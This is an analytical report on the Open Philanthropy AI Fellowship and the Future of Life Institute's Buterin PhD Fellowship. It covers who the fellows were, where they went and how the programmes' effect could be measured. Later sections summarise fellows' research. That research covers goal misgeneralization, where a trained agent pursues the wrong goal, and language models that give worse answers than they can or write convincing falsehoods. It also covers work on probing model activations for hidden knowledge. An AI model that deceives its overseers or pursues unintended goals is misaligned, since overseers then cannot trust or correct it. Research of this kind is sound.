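None of the seven biographies from 2018 mentions alignment or the long-term effects of AI. Felix Berkenkamp came closest, working on robots that learn by trial and error within safety limits. Jon Gauthier built computational models of how people acquire language, and Michael Janner wanted to reproduce human problem-solving in machines. Smitha Milli was the only alignment researcher in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. She studied how a system can learn the preferences of a user who does not behave rationally. Her classmate Aidan Gomez worked on scaling neural networks towards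 trillions of parameters, which is research on making AI more capable.

In the first four classes, 5 of 30 fellows described work on alignment, compared with 8 of 11 in 2022. Erik Jenner wanted alignment techniques that would scale to "arbitrarily powerful future AI systems". Lauro Langosco named AI alignment as his main interest and defined it as building generally intelligent systems that do what their operator wants.

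Several of the classifications are debatable. Ethan Perez, in the 2020 class, worked on learning algorithms that could one day answer questions people cannot. Many alignment researchers would recognise this as a central problem of their field, because it involves training a system on tasks its trainers cannot check. But his biography presents it as a question about learning methods, so he counts under general machine learning. Gleave counts under alignment because he mentioned learning human values, although most of his biography is about robustness. A stricter count, limited to biographies that mention aligning AI with what people value or want, still shows a large change, from 3 of the first 30 fellows to 6 of the last 11.

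Part of the change may be in vocabulary. A student in 2018 who cared about transformative AI had little reason to say so in a public profile that future academic employers would read. Open Philanthropy presumably learned more from the applications than it published. By 2022 the word "alignment" was easier to use. Zhijing Jin's biography uses the field's terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" to describe research on language models.

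The supply of students and hosts had also changed. Jenner, Langosco and Cynthia Chen had all spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, before they won the fellowship. Langosco and Usman Anwar were studying under David Krueger at Cambridge, and Cassidy Laidlaw was a student of Russell and Anca Dragan. In 2017, Dewey had found that hosts and prepared students like these were missing. Open Philanthropy had helped fund Russell's group, so in this case its grants to professors had produced candidates for the fellowship.

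The partnership with the Future of Life Institute also had a large effect on how many fellows described alignment research. All five of the shared fellows did, compared with three of the other six.

### The end of the AI Fellowship

As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants included no class of fellows after 2022. The foundation does not appear to have announced the end of the programme or given a reason.

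Open Philanthropy had invited applications every October from 2019 to 2021, so the next round would have been due in October 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November. If the foundation had already let the round pass, it was not reacting to ChatGPT, though its staff may have come to expect faster progress before the public did. They may equally have decided that the programme was too expensive for what it achieved, or had no one to run it. The public documents don't show which explanation is right.

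The foundation had another way to pay for doctorates. Open Philanthropy's *Career Development and Transition Funding* describes a programme for people at any stage who want a career in reducing global catastrophic risks. Its first example of a suitable applicant is a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to work on risks from advanced AI. The description mentions that the programme absorbed an earlier biosecurity scholarship but does not mention the AI Fellowship, so there is no sign that the foundation meant the programme to replace the fellowship.

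Applicants for Open Philanthropy's career development funding had to explain how the proposed activity would lead to a career that reduced catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy warned that it might reject promising people who could get equivalent support elsewhere, because it wanted its money to make a difference. The programme had no annual class or fixed number of places, and staff aimed to review applications within six weeks. A PhD was one of many activities it could fund. Its other examples included a physicist spending six months learning machine learning and an engineer taking six months to explore careers in AI risk, so someone who thought a five-year PhD was too long could apply for six months of funding instead.

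### The Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute named its first PhD fellows in the summer of 2022, a few months after Open Philanthropy had named its last. The programme takes its name from its donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists terms that closely resemble those of the AI Fellowship. Fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and $10,000 for research costs. The stipend is $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the institute adjusts it to local conditions elsewhere. The institute also reimburses short-listed applicants for the application fees of up to five PhD programmes.

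The institute was stricter than Open Philanthropy about both need and subject. Existing students could apply only if they would not otherwise have funding to work on "AI existential safety". The institute uses this term for two kinds of research. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and of which research could make that less likely. The second is technical research that, if it succeeded, could help reduce the existential risk from AI to extremely low levels. An example is work on giving AI systems objectives that do not reward them for deceiving their human overseers or amassing resources. Interpretability qualifies to the extent that it helps researchers judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in new circumstances.

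Work on preventing smaller harms, such as car crashes or racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, does not qualify automatically. Neither does work that makes AI more competent in general, such as better generative models. Students who want to do either must make it part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Most of the 19 AI Fellows who worked on fairness or general machine learning would have had to present such a plan, and some could not have done so.

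In practice the plan probably mattered more than the topic. The *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) lists among the first fellows Jin, who was to promote language technology for social good and connect it with the study of causes and effects. On its face, this is further from existential risk than much of the robustness research Open Philanthropy funded, but Jin's biography on Open Philanthropy's site explains how the research would help align language models.

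Almost 100 people applied in the first round for the PhD fellowship or a similar postdoctoral one. A panel of 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoc, so about one applicant in eleven succeeded. This rate was far higher than Open Philanthropy's, most likely because the narrower subject attracted far fewer applicants. In 2022 a general machine learning student with some interest in long-term risks could apply to Open Philanthropy but had little to offer the institute.

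Five of the eight PhD students were also AI Fellows: Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Johannes Treutlein. Open Philanthropy and the institute each paid half of their costs, which freed money for other students. Adding the two programmes' fellows together counts these five people twice.

Later classes were much smaller, with only two or three PhD students each, while public interest in AI risk was growing fast. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 15 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. By October it listed 17. Joie Zhang and Lisa Thiergart had joined the class of 2026, and the institute had moved Yawen Duan from the class of 2023 to that of 2026 and changed his listed university from Cambridge to Oxford.

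### The pledge and the pause

By its November 2025 application round, the institute had begun requiring everyone who accepts a Buterin fellowship to confirm that they know its view of certain AI companies. The institute considers it a net negative for humanity when fellows go on to join a company, even on a safety team, that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

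Fellows then agree to a financial penalty if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship. Each month, they would donate half of their gross pay, including any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that they and the institute agree on.

The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. This concern has some merit, because a student who hopes for a job at an AI company, paid partly in shares, has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the company. But alignment researchers have other reasons to work at these companies, which own the most capable models and decide how to train them. A fellow who followed Leike's advice in 2026 and went from a PhD to a safety team at DeepMind would have to give up half their pay. Fellows can still make that choice under the pledge, and half an AI company salary may well be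 more than a full university salary.

The pledge's two-year limit starts only when the fellowship ends. A student who began in autumn 2025 and used all five years would finish in 2030 and remain bound until 2032. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the Metaculus median, the pledge will cover nearly all the time this student has to work on alignment before then. A student who expects AGI in 2050 would be pledging a small part of their career.

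It is not clear when the pledge began. In October 2022 Chen and Jin, two members of the first class, encouraged others to apply for the next and quoted the terms at length. The terms they quoted included nothing about donations or future employers, so the first fellows probably accepted their awards without having to make the pledge.

Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* says the institute will take no applications in autumn 2026, either for this programme or for its fellowships for postdocs and for PhD students who study AI governance in the United States and China. The only reason it gives is that the institute wants to reflect and reassess the programme's direction, and the institute has set no date for a decision. A student who applied in autumn 2026 would normally have started a PhD in 2027 and held the fellowship until 2032, but the institute has not said whether timelines played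 any part. The same page still says that safety research "may take decades to complete", so it is prudent to start now.

### The fellows who had only Buterin funding

Ten of the 15 fellows in the classes up to 2025 were never AI Fellows. They are Stephen Casper, Erik Jones and Alexander Pan from the class of 2022; Duan, Caspar Oesterheld and Kayo Yin from 2023; Luke Bailey and Angira Sharma from 2024; and Samyak Jain and Jared Moore from 2025. Zhang and Thiergart were never AI Fellows either, which makes 12, but they won their awards too recently to have gone anywhere else.

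Casper finished his PhD at MIT and held a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. He is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School, where he can teach and supervise his own students, as a funder hopes when it pays for training as slow as a PhD. Erik Jones had studied robustness at Berkeley. A contributor's profile, Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025), lists him as a researcher at Anthropic in April of that year, less than three years after his award. Under the later pledge, a fellow who made the same move would owe half their pay.

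The institute's list places the other eight at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and Stanford. This is weak evidence of where they are now, because the list also still places Casper at MIT and Erik Jones at Berkeley. The four who won awards in 2024 and 2025 would still be within their five years of funding at the end of 2026.

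## Where the 41 AI Fellows went

Most of the early AI Fellows built successful research careers, but few of those careers are in AI safety. The classes of 2018 and 2019 have had the longest to finish their degrees and find work. Between two and six of their 15 members now work at least partly on safety, depending on how strictly one defines it, and four is the most reasonable figure. Only Smitha Milli's job description mentions alignment. Three others help develop more capable AI at OpenAI or Cohere.

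This count is complete only for the 15 fellows in the first two classes. Two later fellows, Dami Choi and Zhijing Jin, appear below, but the other 24 remain uncounted. Many more fellows in the later classes already described alignment research when they won, so extrapolating from the first 15 would give a misleading total for all 41.

### The first 15 fellows

Each fellow counts once, by main job, based on information published by the fellow or an organisation they have worked with. A job counts as safety if its main purpose is to make AI systems safe, reliable or aligned. University researchers count as working partly on safety if safety or reliability is a central aim of their research, and as other academics if not. "Company AI work" means a company job in AI research or product development that does not count as safety. Nobody in these two classes is known to have left both research and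 AI.

The rule is generous because it counts research on reliability, much of which would be just as useful if transformative AI were impossible. A stricter rule that counted only alignment research would include hardly any of the fellows.

| Fellow | PhD ended | End of 2022 | Latest known job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class of 2018** | | | |
| Felix Berkenkamp | unknown | unknown | research scientist, Bosch |
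| Noam Brown | unknown | researcher, Meta | research scientist, OpenAI |
| Ruth Fong | 2020 | teaching faculty, Princeton | the same |
| Jon Gauthier | 2023 | PhD student | postdoc, UC San Francisco |
| Michael Janner | after 2022 | PhD student | researcher, OpenAI |
| Chris Maddison | 2020 | professor, Toronto | the same |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2021 | postdoc or professor | professor, Carnegie Mellon |
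| **Class of 2019** | | | |
| Julius Adebayo | 2022 | postdoc, Prescient Design | co-founder, Guide Labs |
| Aidan Gomez | unknown | chief executive, Cohere | the same |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2024 | PhD student | professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2025 | PhD student | professor, Georgia Tech |
| Lydia Liu | 2022 | postdoc, Cornell | professor, Princeton |
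| Smitha Milli | unknown | unknown | research scientist, Meta |
| Max Simchowitz | 2021 | postdoc, MIT | professor, Carnegie Mellon |

Berkenkamp's latest job dates from 2024 and Janner's from April 2025, so either may have moved since. "Professor" includes assistant professors, who run their own research groups.

The totals below give a range where a fellow could reasonably go in either of two rows.

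| Main job | 2018 class, end of 2022 | 2018 class, latest | 2019 class, end of 2022 | 2019 class, latest | Both classes, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or alignment | 0 | 0–1 | 0 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| Academic, partly safety | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Other academic | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 |
| Company AI work | 1 | 2–3 | 2 | 1–3 | 3–6 |
| Still a PhD student | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
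| Fellows | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 15 |

### Who might count as a safety researcher

Milli has the best claim to an alignment career. Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli* describes a post in the AI & Society group at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, and research on "pluralistic alignment and collective governance of AI systems". Pluralistic alignment deals with systems that serve many people who want different things. This is alignment in the ordinary sense, though it may have little to do with controlling systems more capable than their designers. Milli came to this research from work on social media. According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Smitha Milli*, their earlier postdoc at Cornell Tech aimed to create algorithms to promote constructive conversation and bridge divides.

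Adebayo is harder to classify. He co-founded Guide Labs, which builds AI systems whose workings people can inspect and correct. Its team found that models trained only for performance give explanations mostly unrelated to how they reach decisions. The company therefore changes the training itself, for instance by making an image generator explain its outputs in terms people understand. MIT News quotes a TechCrunch report on the company's language model, which can trace each piece of text it produces to its training data. If the most capable models worked this way, overseeing them would be much easier. But Guide Labs also develops and sells AI, and its earlier projects include a model for designing proteins. The estimate of four safety researchers includes him because interpretability is the company's purpose, not just a feature of its product.

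Raghunathan and Ilyas are the two professors who clearly work partly on safety. In *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale*, Raghunathan (April 2026) described a way to estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions without labelled answers. She also presented a training method that keeps what a model memorises separate from what it learns in general, so that developers can later remove the memorised part. She is also working on making models more original at tasks such as scientific discovery, which would make AI more capable but not obviously safer.

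Ilyas's research can sound more or less like alignment, depending on the audience. In Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas*, a profile for a community concerned with existential safety, he calls the strange mistakes of image classifiers "a direct microcosm of the alignment problem". The classifiers had found real patterns in the data, but not the ones people see. Stanford University's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* (2024) announced his next appointment and described his work as a search for principles for building predictable and reliable machine learning. Both descriptions justify counting him as partly a safety researcher, but only the first would make him an alignment researcher.

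The estimate of four leaves out Fong and Berkenkamp, though a more generous count could include them. Princeton University's page *Ruth Fong* lists research on understanding models after training and on designing models that are interpretable from the start. She does this research alongside a job teaching introductory courses. According to Bosch's *Our People*, Berkenkamp's fields still include learning within safety limits, which he studied as a fellow. But he is equally interested in getting systems to learn from less data, and a robot that respects its physical limits may still pursue the wrong goal.

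### Good careers in other work

As an investment in talented people, the first two classes did unusually well for PhD students. Of the 14 fellows with a known job, six are professors with research groups, one is on Princeton's teaching faculty, one is a postdoc, two founded AI companies, and four do research at large companies. But a funder trying to reduce the risks of AI also needs to know what they work on.

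Gauthier is a successful researcher, but he studies the brain rather than AI alignment. When he won the fellowship, he announced that he and Open Philanthropy would support work on more interpretable and robust language systems, and discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. He defended his thesis in April 2023. MIT's notice of the defense describes research that used language models to study how the brain understands speech. In one part, he altered the information inside a model and checked how well the result matched brain scans. He used these methods to learn about the brain, though an alignment researcher might use similar ones to learn about the model. He has continued this work at the University of California, San Francisco, since September 2023.

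Liu studies how decisions made by algorithms affect people's welfare, according to Princeton University's *Lydia Liu*. She has also held a residency fellowship as a poet. Karamcheti and Simchowitz both work on robots that learn. Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti* gives his goal as scalable ways for people and robots to work together, and *Max Simchowitz* describes research on the theory behind robot learning. These are worthwhile subjects, and the fellowship's broad mandate allowed them. They are also roughly what all three said they were interested in when they won.

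Kalluri's current job is unknown, but Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Pratyusha Kalluri* describes her research, writing and teaching on how AI moves power towards those who already have it, including through surveillance. Her work centres on AI's large-scale effects on society, which is close to what Open Philanthropy asked of its fellows, though she does not work on alignment.

The fellows who went to AI developers are the hardest for the funder to count as successes. Brown went to FAIR, where he and his colleagues built CICERO, the first AI to play the strategy game Diplomacy at a human level. He then moved to OpenAI to work on multi-step reasoning and on systems that improve by playing against themselves. Janner, in *Michael Janner*, describes working at OpenAI on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT.

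Gomez started a company the year he won the fellowship. The University of Toronto reports that he founded Cohere in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang to make language technology easier for developers to use. The company soon raised $170 million in two rounds. He also completed his Oxford doctorate, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*, and still runs Cohere.

All three help bring advanced AI closer, which leaves less time for alignment research. Their effect on when it arrives is probably small, because OpenAI and Cohere could have hired other people. They may also have brought a concern about risk into companies where it matters, but there is no way to tell from a job title. The fellowship required an interest in AI's long-term effects, and someone with that interest might reasonably decide to help build the technology.

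### How long the fellows took

Nine of the 15 have a known finishing date. They finished an average of 3.4 years after winning the fellowship, but this average combines students at very different stages of their degrees. Maddison, Fong and Simchowitz finished within about two years because they were already well into their degrees when they won. Gauthier, Ilyas and Karamcheti, who were in their first year or had not yet started, took five or six years.

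At least four of the 15 were still students at the end of 2022. Janner was teaching a Berkeley machine learning course as a graduate student that autumn, four years after starting his PhD. Among the fellows who had certainly graduated by then, only Raghunathan was clearly working on safety, though Fong may have been too. Milli may also have graduated by then, but the date is unclear.

Some fellows took much longer than others to reach a position where they could direct other people's research. Maddison was the fastest. He started his doctorate in 2016 and became an assistant professor in 2020, having already spent two years at DeepMind. Simchowitz began his PhD in 2015 and finished in 2021. He then spent three years as a postdoc at MIT and a few months at a research institute in Berkeley, and became a professor in January 2025, almost ten years after starting his PhD. Liu finished in May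 2022 and spent the following year as a postdoc at Cornell before joining Princeton in 2024.

Simchowitz's route is normal for an academic, and nobody in 2019 had much reason to object to it. If he had spent those ten years preparing to lead alignment research, he would have started leading it around the time the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was five years away.

### Fellows who train other people

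Ord had argued that early work is worth most when it brings in more workers, and a professor can train dozens of researchers. Six of the first 15 fellows now hold posts supervising PhD students: Ilyas, Karamcheti, Liu, Maddison, Raghunathan and Simchowitz. Three are at Carnegie Mellon. Fong teaches undergraduates, and Gauthier invites ambitious undergraduates who want to get into research to contact him. That makes eight who teach or mentor, not counting any who help junior colleagues at companies.

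Maddison has the longest record, with six former PhD students and three former postdocs listed in *Chris J. Maddison*. Two of the students, Dami Choi and Daniel Johnson, went to Transluce, a non-profit lab that develops ways to understand and oversee AI systems. Most of the other seven went to technology companies, including Microsoft, Huawei and a drug-discovery company.

Choi was also an AI Fellow, in the class of 2020. Open Philanthropy listed Maddison as one of her two supervisors in that year's announcement, within two years of his own award. He now studies how the structure of data shapes what models learn, and works on AI for medicine and biology. A professor outside safety can therefore train people who go into it. The fellowship probably did not cause this, though, since Maddison was already a DeepMind researcher and well on the way to an academic career.

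Raghunathan's group is closer to what Dewey had in mind when he said the field lacked professors who could host students. According to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, Open Philanthropy helps fund the group, along with Apple, Google and Schmidt Futures. The foundation had also funded her as a student. Her students can work on reliability with someone who takes it seriously as a safety problem.

AGI may arrive before many of the other professors' students finish their PhDs. In 2024 Simchowitz was looking for PhD students to start in autumn 2025. They will probably graduate in 2030 or 2031, around the Metaculus median for AGI. Karamcheti became a professor later, so his students will probably graduate later too. These students can do useful research before they graduate. But the argument that early training multiplies relies on several generations of students, and the first two classes of fellows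 have so far had time to train about one.

Jin advanced faster, from PhD student in Germany and Switzerland in 2022 to assistant professor with her own laboratory at the University of Toronto by 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which shared the cost of her fellowship, lists eleven AI safety papers under the laboratory's name, though the earliest is from her student years. Their subjects include attacks on language models, political bias and cooperation between AI agents.

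### The later classes

Choi and Jin bring the count here to 17 of the 41 fellows. Between four and eight of those 17 work at least partly on safety. The 24 not counted are nine fellows from 2020, all five from 2021 and ten from 2022.

They include the fellows best known for safety work. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave co-founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, and Ethan Perez went to Anthropic to do safety research. Adding these three to the strictest count of the other 17 gives at least seven safety researchers among the 41. The true figure is probably much higher, because many of the later fellows were already studying alignment when they won the fellowship.

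These classes also had less time. Collin Burns, for example, had not yet started his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021 for his interest in trustworthy AI and in aligning it with human values. His fifth year would have ended in 2026. In a count at the end of 2022, many of these fellows would still have been in the middle of their degrees, including some who were already doing good alignment research.

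### Why the count does not measure the fellowship's effect

If a complete count found that 20 of the 41 fellows worked on safety, the fellowship might have caused all 20 of those careers or none of them. Its effect is the difference between what the fellows did and what they would have done without it, and a count shows only what they did.

The fellows' careers looked promising before Open Philanthropy funded them. Four of the first 15 had already won or shared a best-paper award at a leading machine learning conference. Maddison won his in 2014 and Brown in 2017, and Open Philanthropy recorded in 2019 that Liu and Simchowitz had both received the award at the same conference in 2018. A committee that picks people with records this strong will see many of them become professors even if its funding makes no difference.

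Other funders had picked some of the same people. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists a Google PhD fellowship next to the one from Open Philanthropy, and Schmidt Sciences also gave her an early-career award. Each funder could credit her career to its own programme. Even Open Philanthropy could not easily separate the effect of the fellowship from that of its later grants, since it also funded Milli's postdoc and Raghunathan's group.

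The first fellows' research topics when they won are a better clue to who now works on safety. Seven of the 15 worked on general machine learning: Brown, Gauthier, Gomez, Janner, Karamcheti, Maddison and Simchowitz. None of them now works on safety. All six fellows who might count as safety researchers were already studying alignment, robustness or interpretability.

In these two classes, the fellowship does not seem to have turned anyone from general machine learning to safety, but seven people are too few to prove much. If each had a one-in-three chance of switching, the chance that none would switch is (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. If each had a one-in-ten chance, it is about 48%. The evidence therefore counts against a strong effect on fellows' choice of subject but is compatible with a weak one.

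The later fellows don't change this picture much. Hendrycks and Gleave were already studying alignment when they won, and Perez's subject was close to it. Choi may have changed subject more, since she had studied how to train neural networks faster, but she had also wanted to make them more reliable and interpretable. The fellowship might still have kept some of these people in safety who would otherwise have left. Comparing their subjects before and after can't show this, because the subjects would look the same whether or not the fellowship was why they stayed.

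### Comparing fellows with the applicants who just missed out

Open Philanthropy could learn more by using its rankings to compare, for each year, the fellows just above the cutoff with the applicants just below it. If there were five places, the person ranked sixth was probably about as able, and as interested in AI's long-term effects, as the person ranked fifth. If many more of these fellows than of the rejected applicants later worked on safety, the fellowship would be the most likely reason.

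The comparison also accounts for changes in the job market, since both fellows and rejected applicants who graduated in 2023 had many more safety jobs open to them than those who graduated in 2020. Whoever sorts the later jobs into groups should not know which applicants won fellowships, because an evaluator who knew could sort borderline cases such as Milli's and Adebayo's to fit the hoped-for answer.

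Only the foundation can do this, since its announcements name the winners but not the people who came close. It would also run into the small size of its programme. Suppose that half of all fellows go into safety and 30% of near misses do, a difference of 20 percentage points. With 41 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/41 + 0.3 × 0.7/41) ≈ 0.106,

so the 95% confidence interval is 20 points plus or minus about 21. An effect that large would be excellent value for $8.7 million, and the study could still not rule out that the fellowship had done nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the foundation would need about 90 people in each group, more than twice as many fellows as it ever funded.

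Including more rejected applicants would make the comparison somewhat more precise. The first four classes drew more than 1,100 applications, and comparing the 41 fellows with 200 rejected applicants would reduce the margin of error to about 17 percentage points. But the 200th applicant below the cutoff is likely to be weaker than the fellows or less interested in AI risk, so the comparison would again begin to reflect who was selected rather than what the fellowship did.

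Fellows can also influence rejected applicants. More than half of the 41 were at Berkeley or Stanford, where rejected applicants may well have shared an office or a supervisor with them. If a fellow persuaded a rejected friend to work on alignment, that would be an effect of the programme, but it would narrow the measured gap between fellows and rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy wanted to create a community, and the more it succeeded, the more a comparison of the two groups would underestimate the programme's effect.

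A lottery would have given a clearer answer about the fellows themselves. The foundation could have accepted the strongest applicants as usual, then drawn lots for the last few places among those it could not confidently rank. Chance alone would have decided who won in that group, so any later difference between winners and losers could not, on average, be explained by ability or interest. But with five to eleven places a year, a lottery for two or three of them would have taken decades to produce a large enough sample.

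Funders more often ask former participants what a programme did for them. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a shorter AI safety research fellowship, uses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and that their statements about the programme's effect on them are opinions, not controlled estimates. Open Philanthropy has only 41 fellows to find, so it could largely avoid the bias in who replies by looking up every one. Fellows' accounts of the programme's effect would still be opinions, because a fellow who now works on alignment can only guess what they would be doing if their application had failed.

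## What fellows produced before finishing their PhDs

A count of fellows' jobs leaves out what they achieved as students. Five papers by AI Fellows and Buterin fellows show that some did useful research well before they graduated. These papers were selected because they were successful, so they cannot be used to estimate the average for either programme.

### A knowledge test and a list of problems

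Dan Hendrycks was in the second year of his PhD at Berkeley when he won the AI Fellowship in spring 2020. That September, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a test of how much language models know. Students had collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions covered 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

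Hendrycks and his colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-3. They showed it up to five solved examples from a subject, followed by a new question, and took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26%, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had trained on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and his colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%. GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could also differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

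This test is alignment research only in a loose sense. The researchers argued that aligned systems would need to predict human approval, and that models did badly on the questions about law and morality. But most of the test measures capability, and a good capability test also helps developers make models more capable. Researchers still refer to it, for instance in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which shows that it lasted but not that it made AI safer.

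A year later came a research agenda with a clearer connection to alignment, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021). Nicholas Carlini worked at Google and another co-author, John Schulman, at OpenAI. They sorted the field's open problems into four groups:

- robustness;
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and unexpected abilities;
- alignment, which they described as building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify;
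- systemic safety, or using machine learning to reduce the dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

For each group, they proposed projects that researchers could start within a few years. They also argued against waiting, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that found engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development.

One of the monitoring problems was honesty. Language models sometimes gave worse answers than they could. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested looking for contradictions, because a model that contradicts itself cannot be asserting only what it believes. A research agenda has no result to replicate, so its value depends on whether people take up its problems. Collin Burns, who had worked on the knowledge test, cited the agenda when he took up the honesty problem.

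### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning could teach a system the wrong goal even when its trainers rewarded exactly the right one. They posted the first version in May 2021, about a year before Lauro Langosco won the AI Fellowship.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right had always led to the coin during training, and the agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

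To test whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward during training had been correct, but it had given the agent no reason to prefer shape over colour.

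The researchers also found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. This is encouraging, but the remedy requires designers to know which coincidence to remove from the training data. That is easy in CoinRun but could be very hard for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins across the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin in new levels without further information about rewards. These solutions are all for a game, but the original experiment gave other researchers a way to test them that takes few resources to run.

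This paper's authors met through the AI Safety Camp, a short training programme, which funded the work together with Open Philanthropy. The first version therefore cannot be credited to the fellowship. David Krueger, Langosco's PhD supervisor by 2022, joined after the first version and proposed a formal definition and another maze experiment for the conference version. The paper may well have helped Langosco win the award.

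### Looking for knowledge inside a language model

Burns, whom Open Philanthropy had chosen in 2021, was in the second year of his PhD at Berkeley when he, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* in December 2022.

Developers train language models to imitate human writing or to produce answers that people rate highly, and neither guarantees that what they write is true. If the raters can't check an answer, a model may learn to write convincing falsehoods. Burns and his co-authors wanted to find the correct answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, doesn't need correct answers to learn from.

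The method starts with a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), so exactly one of the two statements is true. They run the model on both and record its activations.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. They then train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true:

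p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) stands for the adjusted activations, θ and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The language model does not change.

Training the probe means finding the θ and b that give the lowest loss, averaged over all the questions. For each question, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency condition. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, so if "Yes" gets 0.9, "No" should get 0.1. A probe could meet this condition by giving everything a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence condition, prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. A few examples show why the probe needs both terms:

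| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the researchers averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checked whether the result was above 0.5. A consistent probe has the same loss if all its answers are reversed, so the loss doesn't determine which direction is correct. To measure accuracy, they used whichever direction scored higher on the test questions. This uses a little information about the correct answers, though they described a way to avoid it in principle.

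They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, but left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. The probes' accuracy also depended about half as much on the wording of the question. But a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method missed much of the information in the activations.

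In the most interesting test for alignment, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before each new one to see whether the probe still worked when the model's own answers got worse. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the unusual format may have caused the drop. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, and models behaved similarly when the earlier questions had correct answers. The researchers had no way at the time to test a model that was actively lying.

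### Whether the probe had found the truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind published a rebuttal, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions a banana. Now suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is

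[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0,

which is the lowest possible, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. This shows only that such probes can exist. Training might still favour truth for other reasons.

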